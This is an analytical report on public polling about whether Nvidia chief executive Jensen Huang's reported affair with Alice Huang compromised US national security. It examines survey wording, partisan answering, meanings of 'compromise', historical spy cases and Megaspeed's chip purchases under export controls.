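The question of 10 November, published as YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you that foreign governments are using* (2026), was about spies obtaining information from American technology companies. Its wording takes the spying for granted, so the answers measure only how much it worries people. Someone can be very concerned about espionage in general without believing that this relationship led to any. But that concern could easily lead a respondent who knew nothing else to answer yes when asked about the relationship.

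YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) measured trust in AI executives on 13 November. The question did not name Huang or mention security, and people may distrust AI executives because of jobs, electricity bills or the power of their products. A respondent who distrusts the whole group has less reason to give one member the benefit of the doubt.

The first question was asked two days after Huang's admission and the second after his resignation, so neither provides a baseline from before the scandal. The story may have shaped the attitudes that would otherwise help explain the reaction to it. Separating those attitudes from the reaction would require answers to the same questions from September, or answers from people who had not heard the news.

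In May, 59% of the 1,000 Americans surveyed by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, thought economic relations with China had been more good than bad for the United States. The figure was 78% among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. The survey question was not about espionage, and many people who like cheap imports fear Chinese spies. Still, the party gap suggests that general suspicion of China would push Republicans more than Democrats towards answering yes, which is the opposite of what loyalty to Trump would do.

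### Disapproval that turns into a claim about harm

Moral judgement can change how people answer a question about cause and effect. Mark Alicke (1992) showed this in *Culpable Causation* with a story about a driver who speeds home and has an accident. Some participants read that the driver was hurrying to stop his parents seeing an anniversary present. Others read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. The motive made no difference to how the accident happened, yet participants were more likely to name the driver as its main cause when he was hiding the cocaine.

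The same effect may have shaped answers to this poll. A person who thinks Huang acted badly may find it easier to believe that his actions had bad consequences, without noticing that they have made that inference. Unlike someone who says yes as a protest, this respondent sincerely believes the answer, but the belief rests on disapproval of infidelity rather than on anything about chips or secrets.

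Some evidence suggests that the public reacted to his conduct. According to YouGov's *Huang out*, Nvidia's brand image "has taken a hit" since his affair. But news of the affair and the spying allegation reached the public within days of each other, so researchers can't tell from a fall in the company's image which of them people minded. They could learn more from the late-November Economist/YouGov poll, which included one question on whether Huang's reinstatement threatened national security and another on whether chief executives should be fired for sexual relationships with employees. If people who were strict about workplace relationships also saw a greater security threat than others of the same party who knew as much about the story, that would suggest moral judgement influenced their answers about security.

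### Paying partisans to be accurate

Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment has risen, in ways that favor their own party. Two studies published in 2015 paid some respondents for correct answers to test whether people believe the partisan answers they give.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, by John Bullock and colleagues, reports two experiments. The first was part of a 2008 national survey that YouGov's American arm conducted. Some respondents were told that each correct answer would improve their chance of winning a $200 gift certificate. The average gap between the parties was less than half as large among them as among respondents who were offered no prize. In the second experiment, with online workers, paying for correct answers narrowed the gap by about 60%. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know", to reward people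 for admitting they had no idea, narrowed it by about 80%. These results suggest that a good deal of partisan disagreement comes from people who answer to support their side or to hide that they don't know.

Markus Prior and colleagues found much the same in *You Cannot be Serious*, which covered economic conditions under President George W. Bush. They offered some people a small payment for each correct answer and showed others only an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Payment reduced the partisan gap by roughly half, and the appeal alone also reduced it significantly. The appeal's effect suggests that many partisans treat a factual question as a request for their opinion unless they are told otherwise.

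In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's first inaugurations and asked which picture contained more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters picked the Trump photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. Most of that 15% were probably showing support for Trump.

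Later work has made this explanation look less general. Adam Berinsky's *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018) reports several experiments on the rumours that Obama was a Muslim and that federal officials knew about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance. Each experiment gave people a reason to drop an insincere answer, and hardly anyone did. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar's *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021) describes paying people for accuracy and letting them look things up before answering. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only modestly. Partisans still chose sources that suited them, and their everyday browsing records showed the same habit. Their answers were biased because of what they had already read and believed.

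The claim about Huang is probably more like Berinsky's rumours than the unemployment rate, because it concerns hidden conduct that people can't check against a published statistic. That makes it more likely that respondents believed the answers they gave. Researchers couldn't run the payment experiment on this question, because they can't reward correct answers without knowing which answer is correct. They could still ask respondents to be accurate, or pay them for answering "don't know".

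If 15% of Democrats had said yes purely to make a point, as 15% of Trump voters apparently did with the photographs, they would have added roughly 4 to 5 points to the 54%. Republicans who said no for the same reason would have lowered it.

Another result from the same poll suggests that partisanship alone does not explain the answers. According to YouGov's *Most Americans want at least some congressional effort put into investigating the* (2026), most Republicans said Congress should put no effort into investigating the Trump administration. If they had treated the question about Huang as a question about Trump, most of them would presumably have said no to it too. Only 17% of the whole sample said no, so it is very unlikely that most Republicans did. Distrust of China may have kept many Republicans from following the party line, or they may not have thought their party had a position on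 the question.

### Two other ways to ask

YouGov's headline treats the affair with Alice Huang as a fact and leaves out the spying allegation. If the question did the same, it gave respondents no reason to doubt that the affair had happened as described. Respondents new to the story would also have had to guess why an affair might matter to national security, with a Chinese surname as their main clue. If the question did mention the allegation, it gave even the least informed respondents a reason to say yes, and the 54% is weaker evidence of what people had learned on their own.

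YouGov has asked about Huang in a plainer way. YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026) tells people that he is back two weeks after resigning and asks whether they approve, with no word about an affair or a spy. A security question in that style might run:

> News reports have described a relationship between Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, and a Chinese businesswoman. Have you heard enough about this to have an opinion on whether it has harmed US national security? (If so: has it harmed national security, or has it not?)

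The older experiments suggest that this would lower the shares answering yes and no, and could well bring yes below half. The ratio of yes to no would probably change less. These are inferences, as are the predictions that follow.

The other version gives everyone the central allegation:

> US intelligence officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang worked for China's main intelligence service. Jensen Huang is reported to have had an affair with her. Do you think this relationship has compromised US national security, has not compromised it, or are you not sure?

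This wording would probably draw more yes answers than a question that left out spying, because it would give people who had missed the story a reason to suspect harm. It might draw slightly fewer than a question that flatly called her a spy, since "reportedly" leaves room for doubt. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, published on 4 December, describes "media reports" of an affair with a woman "accused of being a spy" for China's Communist government. It attributes both claims properly, but the word "Communist" could also affect answers by reminding people why they might be alarmed.

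Either version could also include a middle answer, such as "it has put national security at risk, but may not have harmed it". Schuman and Presser found that an explicit middle option often draws 10% to 20% of a sample, or more. In this poll, most of those people would probably otherwise have answered yes, because that is currently the closest answer for someone who sees a risk but doubts that it led to harm.

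YouGov could settle much of this by giving each wording to a random half of one sample. With 814 people in each half and weights as uneven as those in its recent polls, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one Schuman and Presser found with their Russian question, but a shift of three or four points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

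## What it means for an affair to compromise national security

Respondents who said yes in the poll may have meant different things. One may have pictured Alice Huang copying chip designs from a laptop, and another a powerful man with a secret that somebody could use against him. The word "compromised" in YouGov's headline covers both. The public evidence is much stronger for some meanings than for others, so whether the 54% were right depends on what they meant.

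### How the US government uses the word

The US government applies the word "compromise" mainly to information. The Committee on National Security Systems, which writes the rules for the government's most sensitive computer networks, defines it in its glossary as the disclosure of information to unauthorised people, or a breach of a system's rules in which disclosure, loss or tampering "may have occurred". Older editions of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms define it as the "known or suspected exposure" of classified material to an unauthorised person.

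Under these definitions, lobbying for Beijing or smuggling chips would not count as a compromise, since neither need involve a secret. But information can count as compromised on suspicion alone. A security officer who finds a safe open in the morning treats the papers inside as compromised, even though nobody may have touched them, because waiting for proof before changing the codes would be reckless. An official could say in this sense that the relationship had compromised information and still agree that nobody had shown a leak.

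A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. Since 2017, agencies have granted or refused clearances under the thirteen guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Guideline B covers foreign influence. Its warning signs include contact with a foreign citizen that creates a heightened risk of exploitation or pressure, failure to report such contact when required, and unauthorised association with a suspected agent of a foreign intelligence service. Guideline D covers sexual behaviour that is criminal, shows poor judgement or makes a person vulnerable to coercion. An affair does not automatically disqualify anyone from holding a clearance, and it counts for less once nobody can use it to pressure them.

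These rules are relevant to Jensen Huang because he has held a clearance. According to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026), he confirmed this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December but was "not sure" whether he still had one. He also said he had not told the government about Alice Huang because his lawyers had advised him that he didn't have to. A companion directive requires people with access to classified information to report continuing contact with foreign nationals that involves affection or intimacy. The lawyers' advice seems to conflict with that directive if his clearance was active during the relationship, but he may not have had to report it if his clearance had lapsed.

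However, the guidelines are for deciding whether to trust somebody with secrets in future, and under them officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That rule is sensible for granting access, but it is a poor test of whether harm has occurred, because an official could lose a clearance over a relationship that has done no damage.

### Four meanings and what would establish them

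The public's use of the word is wider than the glossaries'. It takes in at least four things, which call for different evidence.

| Meaning of "compromise" | What would establish it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Lost secrets | A particular file or fact that she got through him and could not have had as a customer | Time together, or the chance to look at his phone |
| Foreign influence on decisions | A decision that changed after contact with her and that Nvidia's own interests do not explain | Lobbying that also served Nvidia's profits |
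| Diversion of chips | Serial numbers, shipping records or inspections that place controlled chips with an unlicensed user, and a sign that the relationship helped | Smuggling that a customer would have managed anyway |
| Exposure to pressure | A damaging secret, someone able to reveal it, and a target who could give Beijing something it wanted | An affair that his family and employer already knew about |

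The first three are harms, and the fourth is only a danger. Under the headline's wording, the affair must also have caused the harm or danger. If Megaspeed would have smuggled chips regardless of whom Alice Huang was seeing, the United States may have suffered a loss, but not because of the relationship.

### The argument in three premises

The case that the affair led to lost secrets or foreign influence runs roughly as follows:

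1. Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence.
2. Her relationship with Jensen Huang gave her access or influence that she would not otherwise have had.
3. Something of value to US security passed to China, or some decision changed, as a result.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and readers can easily find each one likely without noticing that all three together are less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the first premise a 90% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

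The first premise rests on an assessment that US intelligence officials reportedly made. A memo that circulated among policymakers in the spring called the woman "an asset of Beijing's Ministry of State Security", according to The New York Times, as cited in Stauffer's *Why Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Affair Is Washington’s Business* (2026). Reuters could not confirm that she had links to Chinese spy services (*US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026).

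One objection is that "asset" is a broad term. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so a businesswoman in the chip trade could hardly refuse to answer a security officer's questions. American analysts might call her an asset for that alone, even if she only passed on industry gossip and the ministry had never sent her to target Nvidia's chief executive. US investigators have also misread ordinary dealings with China before. In 2015 the Justice Department charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with passing American technology to Chinese colleagues. It dropped the case within months, after other scientists explained that the drawings he had shared were of a different device.

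Still, the reported evidence includes more than a year of contact between Alice Huang and a senior Chinese intelligence official, which is more than one would expect from a reluctant source of gossip. The first premise is probably true in some form, though nobody has shown it publicly.

Jensen Huang has confirmed part of the second premise. When YouGov ran its poll, he had admitted infidelity without saying with whom. He first acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang on 1 December, in a written statement to two House committees (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Two days later he told senators under oath that he had met her in late 2023, at a dinner for new cloud customers, and that the relationship was sexual from late 2024 until early 2026.

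But access to him did not necessarily give her access to secrets. An executive of a large customer would have learned about prices and delivery dates anyway, and perhaps something about coming products. For the premise to hold, the relationship must have given her more. It easily could have, since he knew about unreleased chips, which companies were getting scarce supplies, and President Trump's thinking on exports.

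At the Senate hearing, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Jensen Huang whether he still used the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had had access to. He answered that he had new devices and had returned the old ones to Nvidia, according to Associated Press' *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). She asked whether the Senate could have them for a forensic examination, and he replied that he would "love to cooperate". Blunt Rochester assumed, but did not establish, that Alice Huang had access to the devices. An examination might settle whether she did, because computers often keep traces of copied files and secretly installed software. It could not rule out that information was shared in conversation or by photographing a screen.

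### Whether anything passed

The most direct evidence on the third premise is Jensen Huang's denial. In his statement to the House committees, reproduced in Associated Press' *Read the statement* (2026), he said, "I do not believe that I ever provided sensitive or confidential information" to Alice Huang. He also said that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the government had never given him a "defensive briefing" about her, meaning a private warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone.

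His denial covers only what he remembers knowingly giving her. She may also have overheard or copied information, or he may have told her something without thinking it sensitive. In the twelve-hour interview that followed, he repeatedly told lawmakers that he didn't know or didn't recall when they asked about the extent of his dealings with her, according to The Hitavada's *Didn’t believe Alice was a spy* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" to the risks. Witnesses under oath with good lawyers often say "I don't recall", and it need not be a sign of guilt. But if he can't recall how much contact they had, he is not well placed to vouch for everything they discussed.

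No official or news report has identified a secret that reached China through Jensen Huang, which is some evidence against a major leak but hardly any against a minor one. American agencies had reportedly watched Alice Huang for over a year, and people who knew the results talked to reporters at length. If the intercepts had caught her passing on the design of an unreleased chip, one of them would probably have mentioned it. But officials often withhold details that would reveal their surveillance methods. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, withdrew his panel from the December interview and planned to concentrate on information about Nvidia that members can discuss only in a classified setting.

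### Huang's record on export controls

Jensen Huang's views on the export controls did not change after he met Alice Huang, and such a change would have been the clearest sign of foreign influence on him. In May 2023, months before the dinner at which he says they met, he warned in the Financial Times that the chip dispute with China could do "enormous damage" to American technology companies, and argued that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy them. By then Nvidia had designed slower versions of its main data-centre chips to comply with the limits Washington set in October 2022. In July 2023 he joined the heads of Intel and Qualcomm in lobbying officials in Washington against further limits.

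China and Hong Kong brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2023, so Huang had an obvious reason to want to keep it, even if no intelligence service persuaded him to.

Huang's language became stronger during the relationship. In May 2025, at a trade show in Taipei, he called the export controls a failure. But a month earlier the government had stopped Nvidia from freely selling the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Most chief executives would speak more strongly after that. He has also kept to his position since the relationship ended, by his account, early in 2026. In December he told Katie Britt, a Republican senator, that the United States would concede "40-50-60% of the world" to China by decoupling from it. He acknowledged in his statement to the House that there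 must be "boundaries" and that not every sale should go ahead.

This is good evidence that Alice Huang did not give him his opinions. It is weaker evidence that she had no effect, because an intelligence service would naturally pick someone who already favored its position. If she worked for one, she could have encouraged him, given him a useful argument, or told him in advance what Beijing would accept. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, told the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his bill to restrict chip sales to China. To show that she had influenced such lobbying, an investigator would need messages in which she proposed it, or at least evidence of a step that made no commercial sense for Nvidia. No such evidence has become public.

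There may be more to find in decisions that got less attention than the lobbying. ABC News points out that the relationship overlapped with a period when Nvidia was looking into whether Megaspeed was smuggling its chips. The chief executive was secretly involved with a woman whose company his own staff were checking, and he told senators that he had not informed Nvidia of the relationship. That is a serious conflict of interest whether or not she was a spy. If she was acting for Beijing and he softened or delayed the checks for her sake, that would amount to foreign influence on Nvidia's decisions. His own testimony establishes the conflict, but he has not admitted to interfering with the checks, and no public document shows that he did.

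### Exposure to pressure

Much less has to be true for the affair to fit the fourth meaning. A man with great influence over American technology hid a relationship with a Chinese citizen from his company and the government. If Alice Huang reported to the Ministry of State Security, the ministry could have threatened to reveal the relationship. Even if she didn't, Chinese security services watch foreign executives closely and might have found out on their own. So the affair could fit this meaning even if the American officials are wrong about her and nothing passed between the two.

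He may have worried about exposure himself. WIRED reported that Risa Heller's crisis communications firm, known for handling scandals, had worked for him since at least October 2025. The firm also does routine corporate work, so this is only weak evidence that he was worried.

It is hard to judge what he stood to lose. He resigned three days after admitting infidelity, which suggests that exposure would have damaged him whenever it came. But he told senators that he had resigned over a breach of Nvidia's code of conduct, and that breach was a relationship with an employee. There is no public sign that anyone tried to blackmail him, and the secret became much less useful for blackmail once newspapers had reported it.

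A respondent who said yes because the relationship had left Huang open to pressure therefore had a good case that security was in danger for a year or more. Many people would call that a compromise, though a careful lawyer would not.

### Nvidia's denial and the board's investigation

On 8 November, before its inquiry had begun, Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" there had been any compromise. In the same sentence, Nvidia promised that the inquiry would examine all available information, so this was a fairly weak denial.

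YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) makes this complaint at length. YAC News is a small campaigning outlet, but most of its points are about what Nvidia left out of its public documents, and readers can check them. As of 13 November, the company had not disclosed who had set the scope of the outside lawyers' work, which directors were supervising them or whether it would publish the findings. The new chairman, Harvey Jones, had sat on the board with Jensen Huang since 1993 and held Nvidia shares worth about $1.5 billion. A shareholder that large has a strong interest in finding out about a real security problem, but also in the share price, which a public finding of harm would hurt.

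The little that is known about the inquiry's scope comes from the press. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026), CNBC reported that the lawyers would examine whether Nvidia's secrets or national security had been compromised. That would cover lost secrets, but it may or may not cover the handling of Megaspeed.

The board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, before it had the results of the investigation. Nvidia announced at the time that the committee's work would "proceed to conclusion", but no findings had been made public by early December. The directors said they were confident, based on what senior government officials had told them, that his reinstatement posed no national security risk. That judgement was about the future and did not address whether the affair had already done harm.

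People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department had opened no formal inquiry into Jensen Huang, and that there had been no counterintelligence inquiry either. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, relied on continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. Those investigations had found no evidence that Huang was a Chinese agent or had knowingly transferred sensitive technology or information to China. The board was therefore relying on a government conclusion based partly on documents and interviews that Nvidia had provided. Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who leads an association of former national security officials, called the lack of a formal investigation "alarming, if unsurprising".

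The government's view still deserves weight. The investigators could demand records that no journalist has seen, and the spy agencies that had collected information on Alice Huang reportedly had nothing that would justify an inquiry into Jensen Huang. That makes it less likely that he was a willing accomplice. But the word "knowingly" leaves out anything he gave away without realising it. The people who spoke to Reuters also said that Blanche's conclusion could change as the investigations went on.

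### The case that the harm is plain

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had an Affair With a Chinese Spy*, wrote that "National security has been compromised" and called on Huang to resign. The piece appeared on 10 November in his newsletter, which is mostly about AI. He treated the woman's reported recruitment by the Ministry of State Security as fact. He said he would be "very surprised" if Huang had known about it, but thought this made little difference, since Huang knew she was a major customer and sold her billions of dollars' worth of processors.

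The argument for harm rests mostly on the chips. Mowshowitz adds that Alice Huang "did not even have to be a spy", and that there need not have been an affair, for Nvidia's sales to have endangered the country. If that's right, the argument is much stronger because it no longer depends on anonymous officials, but it is also no longer about the affair. Mowshowitz concedes in one of his headings that Jensen Huang would plausibly have treated America as an obstacle anyway. The affair would then matter only if it led Nvidia to keep supplying Megaspeed when it would have dropped another customer. That depends on the evidence about diversion, including chips that recently turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

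A simpler argument for his conclusion doesn't depend on the chips. If an agent of a rival's intelligence service spent more than a year in close contact with the head of the world's most important chip company, it would be surprising if she had learned nothing useful. Even the executive's travel plans, or his mood after a call with the president, would interest an analyst in Beijing. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but its standard is so low that almost any contact with an intelligence officer would compromise national security, including the dinners and receptions that diplomats attend every week.

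The senators who questioned Jensen Huang were also certain that something had gone wrong, but less clear about what. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opens by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and adds that the committee will find out how and when. To jeopardise something is to put it in danger, so Scott's claim is closest to the fourth meaning. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, set the affair aside. She thought the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits by putting security at risk, and why the government had let him.

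Schwartz (2026) reports in *Nvidia* that Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a research and advocacy group, went further and called the spy-thriller framing "misleading". Atherton sees the affair as "fundamentally a corruption problem". So some of the harshest critics would agree that Nvidia's conduct had damaged the country but would still hesitate to accept the claim in YouGov's headline that the affair caused the damage.

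### The Profumo affair

John Profumo was Britain's Secretary of State for War, the minister responsible for the army, when he had a brief affair with Christine Keeler in 1961. Keeler also knew Yevgeny Ivanov, a Soviet naval attaché in London who worked for military intelligence. Profumo denied any impropriety to Parliament in March 1963, then admitted that he had lied and resigned that June. The government asked Lord Denning, a senior judge, to find out whether national security had suffered, and he reported in September.

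On lost secrets, the most serious allegation was that Stephen Ward, a friend of both Keeler and Ivanov, had asked her to find out from Profumo when West Germany would receive nuclear weapons. Denning accepted that she had never put the question to Profumo, and he found no leak. Nor did he find that Moscow had influenced any of Profumo's decisions. He did recognise exposure to pressure, since Keeler might have blackmailed the minister or pushed him for information. By the table's first two meanings, then, Denning's answer was no, and by the fourth it was yes. (Nobody was moving controlled goods.)

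In August 1961 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Norman Brook, acting on advice from MI5, warned Profumo to be careful about Ward's circle. Jensen Huang says he received no such warning about Alice Huang. The FBI briefed Nvidia's leaders at least twice on Chinese espionage methods, but it isn't clear whether the briefings mentioned her or whether he attended.

Denning's finding is open to doubt because he took evidence in private, could not compel witnesses to attend or testify under oath, and began his inquiry after Ivanov had returned to Moscow. In his 1992 memoir, *The Naked Spy*, Ivanov claimed that he had photographed secret papers in Profumo's home. Nobody has confirmed this, and he may have made the claim to sell the book. If the claim is true, Denning was wrong about the leak, but Ivanov would have got access to the papers as a guest in the house, without Keeler's involvement.

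### James J. Smith and Katrina Leung

The closer parallel is an American case involving the same Chinese ministry. James J. Smith, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, recruited the businesswoman Katrina Leung in 1982 to inform on China, and soon began a sexual relationship with her that lasted most of the next two decades. The FBI paid her about $1.7 million. The Justice Department's inspector general examined what went wrong in *A Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006).

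Smith used to take classified documents to her home, where she secretly took some from his briefcase and copied them. In 1991 another agent recognised her voice on a recording of a conversation with a Ministry of State Security officer, and the FBI learned that she had been in contact with the ministry without permission. Headquarters largely left Smith to deal with the problem. He vouched for her, and she stayed on the payroll for about another ten years. The inspector general blamed both Smith and the FBI's weak supervision.

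This case fits the second meaning better than any other example here. The relationship distorted Smith's judgement, which shaped the FBI's decisions, and the written record shows both. As for lost secrets, investigators could prove that Leung had copied documents, but they never proved in court that she had sent them to Beijing.

The courts dealt with very little of this. Prosecutors did not charge Leung with espionage, only with copying and keeping defence information without authority. In January 2005 a judge threw that case out because the government's plea agreement with Smith had barred him from talking to her lawyers. Leung later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about the relationship and to filing a false tax return. Smith pleaded guilty to making a false statement about the relationship. Both received probation. Their convictions did not reflect the damage to national security,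 so the absence of charges against Jensen or Alice Huang is only weak evidence that security was not compromised.

Leung took the papers from Smith's briefcase, so he could truthfully have said of them what Jensen Huang told Congress, that he had not provided them. That would not have helped the FBI. Agents settled the matter with physical evidence, which they obtained by searching Leung's home in California and questioning her. If Alice Huang is in Beijing, as reported, they can neither search her home nor question her. The remaining sources of evidence are the intercepts, which are classified, and the phone and laptop that Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia.

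## Nvidia's chip sales to Megaspeed

Chip shipments are easier to trace than leaked secrets, because every data-centre processor has a serial number and importing thousands of them produces invoices and customs forms. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia have been looking into Megaspeed, but by late November 2026 none of them had publicly shown that it had diverted Nvidia's chips, meaning moved them to users in China without the necessary licence.

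It is undisputed that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that the Chinese company Alibaba rented computing time from it. It is unclear whether any of this broke American rules, or whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang made any difference.

### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed's corporate history matters because American export controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as on where the chips go. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. Swiftdata bought it from Alice Huang's company in November 2023.

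*THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) describes a search for Tan Yong Pong, the 54-year-old Singaporean behind Megaspeed. Cheong and Lim found a corporate trail across Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, but they did not find Tan. The address of Monster Investment, a firm he owns, was a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of the firm. Many legitimate holding companies have no real office, but it is odd to find so little trace of the man behind a business that spends billions.

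Employees had told reporters that Alice Huang stayed in charge of Megaspeed after she resigned in 2023, and officials in Singapore and the United States have since described her role similarly. According to Constantin (2026), in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, Singapore's police treated her as the company's chief executive and chair, and as one of the people who controlled it, when they looked into her conduct. American officials also say she was chief executive as of June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Jensen Huang says their relationship began in late 2024, so for at least part of it she was running one of Nvidia's large customers.

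### How much Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023 and has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg figures that Scribner cites. A server with eight of Nvidia's top processors has cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000 in recent years, depending on the model. At those prices, $4.8 billion would buy about 77,000 to 128,000 processors.

Some coverage reports a smaller figure but a more serious allegation. The Tom's Hardware headline of 7 November links Alice Huang to a company "accused of smuggling $2 billion in AI chips". TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025), a short news summary, describes the allegation as diverting nearly $2 billion in chips to Chinese firms through a Malaysian subsidiary.

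That summary appeared on 10 October 2025, a day after The New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed that put the company's purchases from Nvidia at about $2 billion. As other outlets shortened the story, they most likely began describing the value of everything Megaspeed had bought as the value of everything it had smuggled. If so, Bloomberg's larger figure would also be for Megaspeed's total purchases, but over a longer period or from fuller records.

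If the smuggling figure were literally true, about two-fifths of Megaspeed's purchases would be missing, or 32,000 to 53,000 processors at the prices above. Inspectors who visited every site and checked the serial numbers could hardly miss a gap that large. Diverting far fewer chips would still be a serious breach, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many Megaspeed diverted, if any.

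### Shipping chips and renting them out

When a Chinese company rents chips in, say, Malaysia instead of importing them, its engineers send their data and programs to the chips over the internet and download the results. An AI model trained this way works as well as one trained in Shanghai, but the chips stay where American inspectors may be able to visit them, and the data centre can cut the customer off.

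Until November 2026, American rules restricted shipping advanced chips but generally not renting them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, changed this when it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future restrictions on their supplies.

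The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. This could matter to Alibaba, a large online retailer that also develops AI models.

The bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which implies that the existing ones did not go that far. Megaspeed could therefore rent computing time to Alibaba for ordinary commercial work without breaking American rules. Nvidia also did not need a licence merely because its chips were going to Singapore or Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the same rule introduced that requirement for those two countries and for Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with the bureau citing the risk of diversion.

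However, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. The Commerce Department announced this rule in October 2023, and it took effect in November, the month Swiftdata bought Megaspeed. The timing would fit an attempt to make a Chinese-controlled company look Singaporean, as would the fact that police described Alice Huang as a controller long after the sale. But the rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, not on the nationality of the person running it. To prove a breach of this rule, prosecutors would probably have to trace Swiftdata's ownership to a company in China.

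The bureau justified its rule by arguing that models trained on rented chips could support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and weapons development. If that's right, Megaspeed's legal rentals may have been damaging American security for years. Someone who told YouGov that national security had been compromised may have had this in mind, but the harm would be mainly the fault of the rules and have little to do with an affair.

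### What inspectors and police have found

American officials suspected illegal diversion as well as rentals. The Department of Justice (2026) gave a timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers interviewed Alice Huang and visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, which is meant to confirm that a buyer has the goods and is using them as declared.

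Constantin dates the check to 24 June and adds that Singapore's police interviewed her that day and held her passport. The two departments did not disclose what the agents found. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the visit evidently didn't clear Megaspeed. But many criminal investigations end without charges, and the statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

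Singaporean police and customs officers began their investigation in February 2025, on their own initiative, because they suspected false declarations about the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so the police were investigating whether anyone had broken Singaporean law. They could have cleared everyone involved without deciding whether chips had gone to China.

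Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the Singapore authorities found insufficient evidence against Huang and cited the limited information they had received. They had asked in 2025 for information on Super Micro, the American server maker, but had got little help. They concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role at Megaspeed. She left Singapore on 26 February 2026 and is barred from returning. Her false account suggests that she expected trouble from being in charge, though not necessarily over smuggling.

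Constantin also mentions that Singapore has charged four people and four companies over server deals. Megaspeed is not one of those companies, which the Singapore Police Force (2026) identifies as three firms in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still under way in late November. Malaysia is checking whether the chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported were later shipped elsewhere.

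The closest thing to physical evidence of diversion is the reported presence of Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This would be very strong evidence if the chips were a controlled type and their serial numbers matched chips Megaspeed had bought. Without a match, the chips could have come from elsewhere, because Nvidia has legally sold several less powerful models in China and smugglers with no connection to Megaspeed have also supplied the Chinese market.

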